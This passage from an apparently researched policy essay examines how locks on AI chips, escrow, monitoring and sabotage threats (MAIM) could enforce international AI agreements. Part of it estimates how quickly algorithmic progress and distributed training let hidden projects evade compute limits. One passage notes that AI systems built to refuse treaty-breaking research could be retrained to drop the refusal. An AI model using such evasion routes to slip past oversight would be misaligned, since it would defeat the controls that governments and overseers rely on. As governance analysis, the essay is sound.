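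*Break-up of the U.S.S.R* (Blair, 1992) describes how much control Ukraine had gained over the missile forces. Ukraine paid their support staff, controlled the staff's promotions and made them swear allegiance. It had also acquired a crude veto over launches, because its president could cut communications at a headquarters in Vinnytsia through which Moscow's orders normally passed. But Moscow could bypass Vinnytsia in an emergency, and the Russian general staff still held the codes that unlocked the weapons.

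Blair thought the Soviet safeguards were stricter than those of any other nuclear power, but he expected them to resist an attacker "for only a finite length of time". He was thinking mainly of mutinies and civil war. A government with its own engineers could work on the locks for longer and with better equipment. According to Time magazine, senior Russian officers said Ukraine was doing all it could to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They thought Ukraine was most interested in its 500 air-launched cruise missiles and nuclear gravity bombs. Blair had singled out long-range cruise missiles as poorly protected because the main lock was often on the container or launcher rather than the weapon.

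The officers had a motive to alarm Western governments, which were pressing Ukraine to give the weapons up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) says Ukraine could not use them and never had an arsenal of its own. Both accounts could be true, because a country that can't fire a weapon today may be able to in a year.

Ukraine lacked the codes, and it would have had to replace Russian maintenance of the missiles as well as break the lock. Time reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers carry out routine maintenance, and that the Russians feared the missiles were deteriorating. The alternative was to remove the nuclear material and build new bombs without PALs, but Ukraine had no factory for that.

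In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to hand over the warheads, and the last one left in 1996. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government knows how hard it had tried to break the codes, so we can't tell from this case how long a PAL would hold against a determined state. But the locks kept the weapons out of immediate use while the three governments negotiated. An agreement to limit AI for a decade would need locks that held against a state for much longer than the Russian officers expected theirs to last.

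### Weapons that need their supplier

Many weapons have no unlock code but stop working properly when their supplier stops helping. In early 2025 rumours spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, a fighter jet it sells to its allies. Kellerman says in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that no such switch exists, but he quotes a *Wired* article in which a former American defence official describes a "kill chain" that is "essentially controlled by the United States". The jet needs constant maintenance, software updates, and American intelligence for mapping and targeting, all of which Washington could withhold.

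Nobody has publicly tested how long an F-35 would remain useful without them. Iran bought 79 F-14s, an older American fighter, in the 1970s, and the United States cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran still flew the planes throughout its war with Iraq and kept some in service for about four decades by stripping parts from grounded aircraft, making its own and buying others on the black market. The F-35 depends much more on software and fresh data, so a cut-off would probably weaken it sooner, though it might still fly.

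A live service can stop much faster. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, since the first weeks of the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022. That September it wanted to use Starlink to guide a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea, but had no coverage there. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Musk replied that it had never been on there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown of existing coverage during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

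In both versions of the Crimean story, one man's decision kept the drones from their target. In February 2026 SpaceX used the same control point against the other side, when it and the Ukrainian government began to admit only registered terminals, to cut off the ones Russian troops had acquired. In each case the troops still had their weapons and could look for another way to communicate.

### Rifles, improvised drones and soldiers

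A rifle can fire without permission or data. It can work for decades, and so many factories make ammunition that no single supplier can withhold it. Inventors have built guns that fire only for their registered owner, but putting locks on new guns would not affect the roughly one billion ordinary firearms already in the world.

Small attack drones are nearly as independent. Workshops in Ukraine and Russia build them with free software and hobbyist motors, cameras and circuit boards. Jamming the radio link is a crude way to lock a drone from outside, so both armies now steer some drones through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them.

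Soldiers have no control point either. Mycio recalls that in February 1992 a regiment of tanker pilots at the Uzin bomber base declared their loyalty to Ukraine and refused an order to fly their planes to Russia without Kyiv's knowledge. The general staff in Moscow had codes for the warheads but no similar means of controlling the pilots. A state secures its soldiers' obedience through pay, oaths and the threat of punishment. These work more like bonds than locks, and they fail when enough soldiers decide to disobey together. In June 2023 fighters of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow. They stopped only after their leader made a deal with the government.

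### Seizing the chips or the keyholder

A government that wants to escape a lock on its AI chips can send soldiers into the data centre and expel the inspectors. But if the chips have a good cryptographic lock and need regular licences from abroad, the government gains very little until its engineers have defeated the lock on thousands of chips.

Coercion works better, because people hold the keys. In January 2025 kidnappers in France cut off a finger of David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, to extort a ransom in cryptocurrency. Ledger makes devices that protect the private keys to cryptocurrency, but they can't protect their owners from violence. A government can also coerce a keyholder with a court order and the threat of prison. The parties to an agreement can make this harder by dividing the key among people in several countries, so that no single government can arrest enough of them.

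An attacker might also destroy the office that issues the licences. As with the financed car, chips that need regular permission would then stop, including those whose owners kept the agreement. Chips that run until they receive a stop signal would keep going, so a cheat could escape the lock by destroying the office with a missile. Backup offices in several countries reduce both risks.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

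Destroying a data centre is easier than capturing it and doesn't require a key. Chan (2026) notes in *Iran's revenge* that data centres have guards, fences and cameras to keep intruders out, but none of these can stop a missile. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The fire-suppression systems added water damage. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

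Russia and Ukraine then attacked each other's data centres. On 23 September a Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv site of the hosting company MiroHost. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*, Russian strikes on internet providers and data centres in Kyiv that month disrupted access for about 100,000 households. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company that develops AI models. On 8 October they shut down the Sasovo site, which had two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers. They disabled several modules at Kaluga the next day and shut down a third site, in the Vladimir region, on 11 October.

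The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that Yandex had blurred the satellite images of its cloud data centres on its own maps, but this did not prevent the attacks. Russia's power grid operator had announced in 2024 that it had connected the company's largest data centre, which needs up to 49 megawatts. That is a little over a third of what 100,000 H100s draw before cooling, so a site for training the largest models would be even harder to hide.

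The long-term damage to Yandex is uncertain. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which found all three supercomputers out of action. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so soot from the fires had entered the racks. Cleaning them could take half a year, and replacing the Nvidia A100 chips could take years because of sanctions. UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet reporting in wartime. Mint's *Decoded* agrees that the chips would be hard for Russia to replace, but leaves open how much the strikes will set back Russian AI.

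An attacker who destroys a data centre deprives the owner of its computing power but doesn't gain any. That may be enough for a government that only wants to stop a rival's project. Unlike a lock, destruction can't be reversed, and it affects everyone who uses the building. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) quotes the founder of a dating app whose 8,000 users couldn't open it after the Sasovo strike.

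Destroying a site also does not destroy what has been copied elsewhere. Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Scientific American* that only about one in 20 of MiroHost's customers suffered from the loss of its Kyiv site, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. AWS told its customers in September that it could not restore data held only at the two sites struck in the Emirates, but most of those customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups. An AI developer with a spare copy of its model weights would lose hardware and time in such an attack but keep the model.

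### Hobbes and the sword

Hobbes doubted that people could rely on any agreement without force behind it. He was writing about covenants, in which at least one side has to perform later. Where no common power rules over both sides, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because promises are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Any reasonable suspicion therefore releases either side from the agreement. A ruler who can punish both removes that suspicion, so either can safely go first. This is why Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He saw no such ruler over kings, whom he compared to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other.

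Ukraine's disarmament supports this argument. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia put nothing in escrow and none of the three undertook to fight for Ukraine. Ukraine handed over its nuclear warheads within two years. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Hobbes relied on a sovereign to enforce agreements by force. Machines can solve part of this problem without force. With money in escrow, neither side has to trust the other to pay, and a lock on chips can keep both sides within a limit from the start, so neither has to disarm first.

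A machine that locks a resource has a physical location, and someone has to protect it there. A vending machine at a railway station relies on the police to come if someone attacks it with a crowbar. Russia's reserves stay frozen at a depositary in Brussels because Russia can't march in and take control of it. If the depositary were in a small country next to Russia, without allies, the lock would be much weaker. Cryptography reduces the need for guards because no army can forge a signature, but an army can still capture the chips and the people who sign.

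Locks therefore reduce the force an agreement needs but don't eliminate it. The police don't have to attend every sale at the vending machine, and two rival governments with locked chips would not have to threaten each other over every training run. The governments would still need a way to respond if one of them stormed its own data centre and had its engineers try to break the locks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

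In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states use sabotage to stop rivals from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to break any AI treaty not backed by the threat of force. They also think a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would act to stop it, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Each state can therefore expect others to disable its project before it succeeds, and so has less reason to begin. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

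Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that starts with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the training data or hackers spoil a training run. A state could then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that fire missiles at it. At the top of the ladder, the state would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could escape these measures by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the unfinished site.

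The attacks of 2026 support the claim that large data centres are easy to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues had worried about hypersonic missiles, but drones were enough. The attacks give less support to the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents such strikes. Russia struck Ukrainian data centres even though Ukraine could strike back, which it did within weeks, in what President Zelensky called "our tit-for-tat response". Both countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so the threat of one more strike can't have mattered much. Governments at peace have more to lose and might be more cautious.

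Deterrence also requires a state to know what its rival is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage keep the situation stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. A project hidden among consumer services would be hard to single out, and a mistaken strike could start the conflict the threats were meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and want large data centres built far from cities.

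*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could improve surveillance and computer security enough to make covert sabotage impossible. A state would then have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing, which the article calls dangerously unstable. A government might wrongly doubt that its rival would risk a war over a training run.

Sabotage, like a lock, mostly delays an opponent. The cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Iran's engineers still knew how to enrich uranium, so Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued.

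Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which they count as sabotage that several states carry out together. Such a switch would have clear advantages over a missile, because it stops the chips without hurting anyone and the parties can turn them back on if they have made a mistake. A government might accept the switch because it fears an attack, and if it later broke the lock, its rivals could still attack the data centre. The threat of force would then back up the switch, much as the threat of repossession backs up the starter device in a financed car. But unlike a lender, whose records a borrower can ask a court to check, a government that wrongly suspects a data centre answers to nobody before it attacks.

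## How long a lock on chips can limit what spreads as knowledge

A lock on AI chips can fail even if nobody attacks it. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a project that needs 20,000 chips today may need a few dozen some years from now, and a few dozen chips are far easier to keep outside the lock. The argument runs as follows:

1. Building a dangerous AI model takes both compute and knowledge.
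2. If a project can't do without an input, a lock on that input limits the whole project.
3. Growing knowledge steadily lowers the amount of compute the project needs.
4. The lock therefore loses reach over time, until the chips outside it are enough.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this would force governments that limit the size of training runs to keep lowering the limit, and a dangerous model could eventually be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, controlling compute would probably no longer work at all.

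The first premise holds for training a new model, but someone with a copy of a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. The second and third premises are less certain.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes if it can. Left and right shoes are complements, while gas and electric heating are substitutes.

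Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply the compute used to train a model by the efficiency of the methods and call the product effective compute. A project with no chips has no effective compute, however good its methods are. But a project that loses nine tenths of its chips regains its original effective compute once its methods are ten times as efficient. The second premise is therefore true only for a given state of knowledge, and a lock that leaves a project some chips limits it only until better methods make up for the loss.

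Improving the methods also takes chips for experiments. Whether a lock slows this research depends on how easily the researchers can make up for lost chips. A standard way to describe this is

F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is the compute available for research, L is the labour of the researchers and F is the resulting research effort. The number σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. They are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Suppose that a laboratory has 100 units of each, so that F is also 100, and a lock then cuts its compute to 1. If σ is ½, research effort falls to just under 2, and even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't raise it above 2. If σ is 2, it falls only to about 30, and the laboratory can restore it to 100 by employing 3.6 times as many people.

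Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, researchers and chips can probably replace each other easily. This version of the calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make them good substitutes.

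The second version counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could afford. Leading models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each operation became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

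The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because using a single ratio in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

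Even if the second version is right, a lock may not be much safer, because that version describes companies that wanted to improve the largest models in the world. A hidden project with one server needs methods that work on one server, and it can run experiments of that size on the machine it already has. Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s supports this.

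The formula also changes if AI systems can do the research, because chips then supply labour as well as compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu worked out when progress would become explosive on a fixed stock of chips. If chips and labour are substitutes, this would happen as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, each improvement would have to make the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the process could stall if there aren't enough people to do the tasks that AI can't, or enough compute to train the next model. A lock on large clusters would, by design, create a shortage of training compute.

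### How fast the need for compute falls

The third premise has good support, but estimates of the speed vary greatly. In a 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and others compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year. They counted only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. To estimate efficiency gains, they used 12 models in Meta's Llama series to estimate how much a model improves from extra compute alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. Their main estimate was that efficiency rose about 6-fold a year, but the figure ranged from 2-fold to 50-fold depending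 on which family of models they used.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures catch-up more directly, using models released between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody has first reached it. For each level of a widely used index of test scores, the paper fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year by a weighted average.

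| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| MIRI (2025), measured | 16- to 60-fold | | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |
| MIRI (2025), overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catch-up |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All stages of training |

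The influential *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one of the lower estimates, 2- to 6-fold a year, and mentions that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on many tests. Even the 3-fold figure could be too high. Epoch AI reports Whitfill's criticism that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of it, because the calculation assumes that at any one time all companies are equally good.

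MIRI's figures are the easiest to doubt. In the main analysis, the yearly gain was about 2-fold at one level of the index and 30,000-fold at another. Better methods alone can't explain the second figure. It was partly due to xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusual amount of compute to reach a score that Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that newer models are also more likely to score well because they practiced on the tests, and that many of them need less training because they think for longer when they answer. Still, the critic agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up. The critic predicted that a model as good as one of DeepSeek's would need about 13 times less compute a year later, and MIRI's author predicted 20 times less.

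A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better and used about a tenth of the training compute of the company's Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier.

Which estimate of the catch-up rate applies to a lock on chips depends on whether governments impose it before or after somebody builds a dangerous model. Catch-up is fast partly because newcomers can distil the models ahead of them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it was distilled from and took 3 per cent of the training compute. Followers could distil a dangerous model in the same way, but only if somebody had already built it and its answers were available. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce known abilities, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't by itself let a developer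 go beyond the best existing model. The slower estimates are therefore probably the better guide if governments lock the chips before anyone has built a dangerous model.

### From 20,000 chips to one server

These rates can be turned into a rough lifetime for a lock. Suppose that a dangerous model takes C FLOP to train with today's methods, that an unlocked cluster can supply U, and that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of a each year. After t years the model takes C/aᵗ FLOP. The unlocked cluster is enough once this has fallen to U, which happens after

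t = ln(C/U) / ln(a)

years. Take 10^26 FLOP for C, which 20,000 H100s could supply in about five months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Eight H100s running for a year at the same 40 per cent supply about 10^23. The requirement then has to fall a thousandfold, which takes 6.3 years at 3-fold a year, 3.9 years at 6-fold and 2.5 years at 16-fold. The table adds two larger clusters, of which the last is the size at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply.

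| Unlocked cluster, running for a year | FLOP supplied | Years at 3-fold | Years at 6-fold | Years at 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 10^23 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 80 H100s | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 750 H100s | about 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

These results are illustrative. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, or whether today's methods could produce one at any size. But the length of the lock grows with the logarithm of C, so errors in C have a limited effect. If the model took ten times as much compute, the lock would last 2.1 years longer at a yearly gain of 3-fold and ten months longer at 16-fold. The yearly gain makes a bigger difference, and estimates of it vary the most.

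The formula also assumes that the hidden project learns every new method immediately, but some methods are company secrets, which would delay the project. Memory also limits the size of the model it can train. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, so eight H100s, with a total of 640 gigabytes, can hold a model of around 40 billion parameters. The owner can move some of the data to slower memory, but training then takes longer.

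Cheaper hardware shortens the delay a lock can impose. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a project with a fixed budget would need 6.3 years using the same chips. If it could replace its chips every year, with computing power per dollar rising about 1.3-fold a year, it would need 5.1 years. A lock built into all new chips would prevent this speedup by leaving the project with its old chips, but the project could still use better methods on them.

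Governments could respond by tightening the lock to cover smaller clusters. A threshold of 20,000 H100s would have to fall to about 80 after five years if the number of chips needed fell 3-fold each year, or after two years if it fell 16-fold each year. Governments would then have to inspect many more owners, most of them innocent. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could instead monitor a large share of the chips from the beginning, which would avoid repeatedly lowering the threshold but place the burden on everyone much earlier.

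### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important methods help large training runs much more than small ones. The formula leaves this out because it treats a better method as equally useful at every size. If they are right, small clusters may have gained much less from past progress than the usual estimates suggest.

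They began with a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested since the LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold. The 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

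Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of quality to 29-fold at a higher one. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and found a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the move to the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole period may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

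The need for scale could also slow the search for new methods. A method that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers without large clusters might never notice it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* draws a similar distinction between innovations that depend on compute and those that don't. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. Barnett reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but he didn't measure how much each method helped.

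This is the best reason to think that a lock on chips could last longer than the formula suggests, but it is weaker for a project that has a modern server. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below 10^18 FLOP. A server with eight H100s supplies 10^23 FLOP in a year, about eight times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues found the 3,360-fold gain. A hidden project with one such server would therefore have enough compute to get most of the benefit of the transformer.

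The finding matters more for future progress. If efficiency seemed to rise every year mainly because developers kept using the same few methods at a larger scale, it should rise more slowly once a lock stops them from scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure can be misleading. In their analysis, a series of ever larger transformers gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with slightly older transformers. The gain depends on switching from LSTMs to transformers, which a project that already uses transformers can't do again.

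This criticism applies less to MIRI's catch-up figures, which hold ability fixed and count the compute that later models actually used. Better data may explain much of the fall in compute they show. Epoch AI thinks it probably accounts for most of the recent gains, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a nearly 5,000-fold rise in compute explains most of the improvement in the top models, while small, efficient models owe much more to shared progress and to methods that companies keep to themselves. A hidden project would have the shared progress, but perhaps not the companies' private methods.

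Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate to 10^23 FLOP from experiments five orders of magnitude smaller, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Better settings might have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up since the transformer replaced them. Larger experiments could settle much of this, but so far the evidence for a slower decay isn't precise enough to estimate the difference in years.

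### One training run in many buildings

A project can spread its chips across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Distributed training reduces this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then send one another only the overall changes, average them and continue from the result. In the original experiments, eight groups of machines communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the model was about as good.

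In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than the one server in the table supplies in a year. The run showed that an ordinary internet connection can be enough to train a model of that size, but leading models take more than a thousand times as much compute.

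If a project has n sites that each supply U, and loses some of the work to slow connections so that only a share e is useful, the formula becomes

t = ln(C/(n × e × U)) / ln(a).

With a hundred servers of eight H100s each and half of their work lost, the lock would last 2.7 years instead of 6.3 if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and 1.1 years instead of 2.5 if they become 16 times as efficient. Each server would use too little power for an electricity company to notice. Barnett warns that progress in distributed training could significantly challenge rules that limit the scale of training, and suggests measuring how much compute researchers need to develop such methods.

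The owner would still have to obtain 800 chips without a lock and find people to look after them in a hundred places. That would give customs officers, suppliers and informers more chances to discover the project. A rule that counted all the chips under one owner's control would apply to them wherever they were, but inspectors would first have to find out that they had the same owner.

### Less time to respond

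A lock can also lose value because the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and their total computing power doubles every six months.

Suppose the lagging country secretly resumes its research. If it does so on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have many more chips. While both countries complied, a comparison of their models would show the same gap, but the leader would have less and less time to discover a breach and restart its own programme.

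Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter such a breach. In the example, each country values the pause at 2.5, an undetected advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors have a chance p of discovering the cheat in time, cheating brings on average

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

which is no better than 2.5 once p reaches about 32 per cent. If findings arrive at random at a rate of m a month, the chance of one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires more monitoring for the same deterrence. Both countries have to pay for it, and neither will pay more than it gains from the pause.

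With the costs Gan chose, the two countries can afford enough monitoring as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the window is shorter than that, and voluntary cooperation can no longer work. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 31.8. The calculation ends there because so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before the other country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't afford the agreement even at the start.

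These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. Different assumptions change the results considerably. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends after 10.9 months instead of 18.9. A rival with as many chips as the leader but still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement would be possible only with cheaper monitoring. The standard of deterrence is also rather low. In the example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time, and a nervous government might want a higher chance of detection.

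The idea behind the dates is more useful than the dates. A lock on all new chips would stop or at least slow Gan's clock, since a secret project could no longer use the chips installed during the pause. It wouldn't stop people from finding better methods on the small clusters they were allowed to keep. In Gan's model, both countries give up that research as soon as the pause begins, and inspectors would have to make sure that they did.

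Gan also compares ways for a leader to gain time against a rival that hasn't agreed to anything. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on hardware, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the speed at which the leader's methods reach the rival lengthens it to 14.9. In this example, the leader would gain more time by guarding its knowledge than by restricting chips. However, Gan doesn't compare the costs, and knowledge is much harder to guard than chips.

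## Which promises can be secured with locks and escrow

Gan's two countries promise each other that they will stop developing more capable AI. To keep that promise, they have to give up both large training runs and the research that would make small ones more effective. Governments might also promise not to release model weights or not to attack each other. These promises concern conduct, but locks and escrow control resources, so a machine can prevent a breach only if the breach requires a resource that can be locked. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the breach and penalize the offender.

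| Promise | Can a lock prevent a breach? | Can a bond punish it? | Who has to detect it? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to train above a limit | Yes, on chips that have the lock | Yes, if somebody finds the run | Chips, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Yes, if someone deletes every copy of the model |
| Not to do certain research | Only experiments that need locked chips | Seldom, because a small team is hard to find | Colleagues, auditors, informants | No, once others know the method |
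| Not to release weights | Yes, while every copy is on controlled hardware | Yes for open publication, less so for a secret transfer | Anyone who sees the file online; otherwise informants and spies | No |
| Not to attack | Only attacks that need a locked weapon or chip | Yes, if the victim can prove who did it | The victim and its investigators | Damage to property often, deaths never |

Locks work best on large training runs, which require chips. The lock could be as simple as a slow cable. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange while they train a model together. Data centres could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would not have to read code, but they would have to check that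 nobody had laid a faster cable. Training methods such as DiLoCo weaken the lock because they cut the traffic between chips 500-fold.

Research is the hardest of the four to control. Locked chips stop only experiments that are too large for a researcher's other machines. To control smaller experiments, governments need informants, auditors and most of the other measures in Scher's catalogue. Scher and Thiergart describe another lock that would matter if AI systems did much of the research. Developers could design these systems to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. In 2024, they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of development, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The lock would also fail if the owner could retrain the system to stop refusing.

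A developer can post a bond that it forfeits if it publishes its model's weights. It can't hide publication, so the penalty is easy to trigger, but a program that finds the weights online can't identify who put them there. A rival could steal the weights and publish them to make the developer lose its bond. If the rules excuse theft, a developer that wants to publish can stage a theft and keep its bond.

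Attacks raise the same problem of proof. Iran could see that something had wrecked its centrifuges at Natanz, but an escrow holding an American bond would have needed evidence that the United States was responsible.

### Hostages

A bond can back a promise about conduct that no lock can control. People used hostages in this way long before banks existed. In *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, Kronman (1985) considers how people can secure contracts without a state to enforce them. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to ordinary business in 1983. A supplier may hesitate to build a machine useful to only one customer, because the customer could cancel the order. If the customer pays part of the cost in advance and forfeits that money by cancelling, the supplier can safely build the machine.

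Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, repeats an example from Schelling. A kidnapper has lost her nerve and wants to free her prisoner, but she fears that he will go to the police, and he can't make a believable promise not to. If he has committed a crime, he can confess it to her. She can then expose him if he informs on her, so she lets him go.

Raub turns this into a condition. Suppose that someone receives R if he keeps a promise and a larger amount, T, if he breaks it. A hostage that is worth K to him will hold him to the promise if

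K > T − R,

which means that he must value the hostage more than what he would gain by cheating. It doesn't have to be worth anything to the person who holds it.

A hostage may work better if the holder doesn't value it. One that she values can compensate her for a breach, as Raub points out, but it can also tempt her to invent one. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one abroad as a hostage. He should send the plainer one, because the other court will be less inclined to keep her. If two governments put money in escrow and each receives the other's deposit if the other breaches, both have a reason to make false accusations. The contract could send forfeited money to a third party instead, but then the victim would get nothing.

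Raub adds that a willingness to give a hostage can itself be informative. An employee who buys a house near a new job loses money if he soon leaves, so the purchase suggests he doesn't expect a better offer elsewhere. Similarly, a government that accepted locks on its own chips would give its rival some evidence that it wasn't planning to cheat, though a government with a hidden stock of chips might accept them too.

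Hostages do not always secure a promise. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William hostage in return for giving John time. John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who eventually went home.

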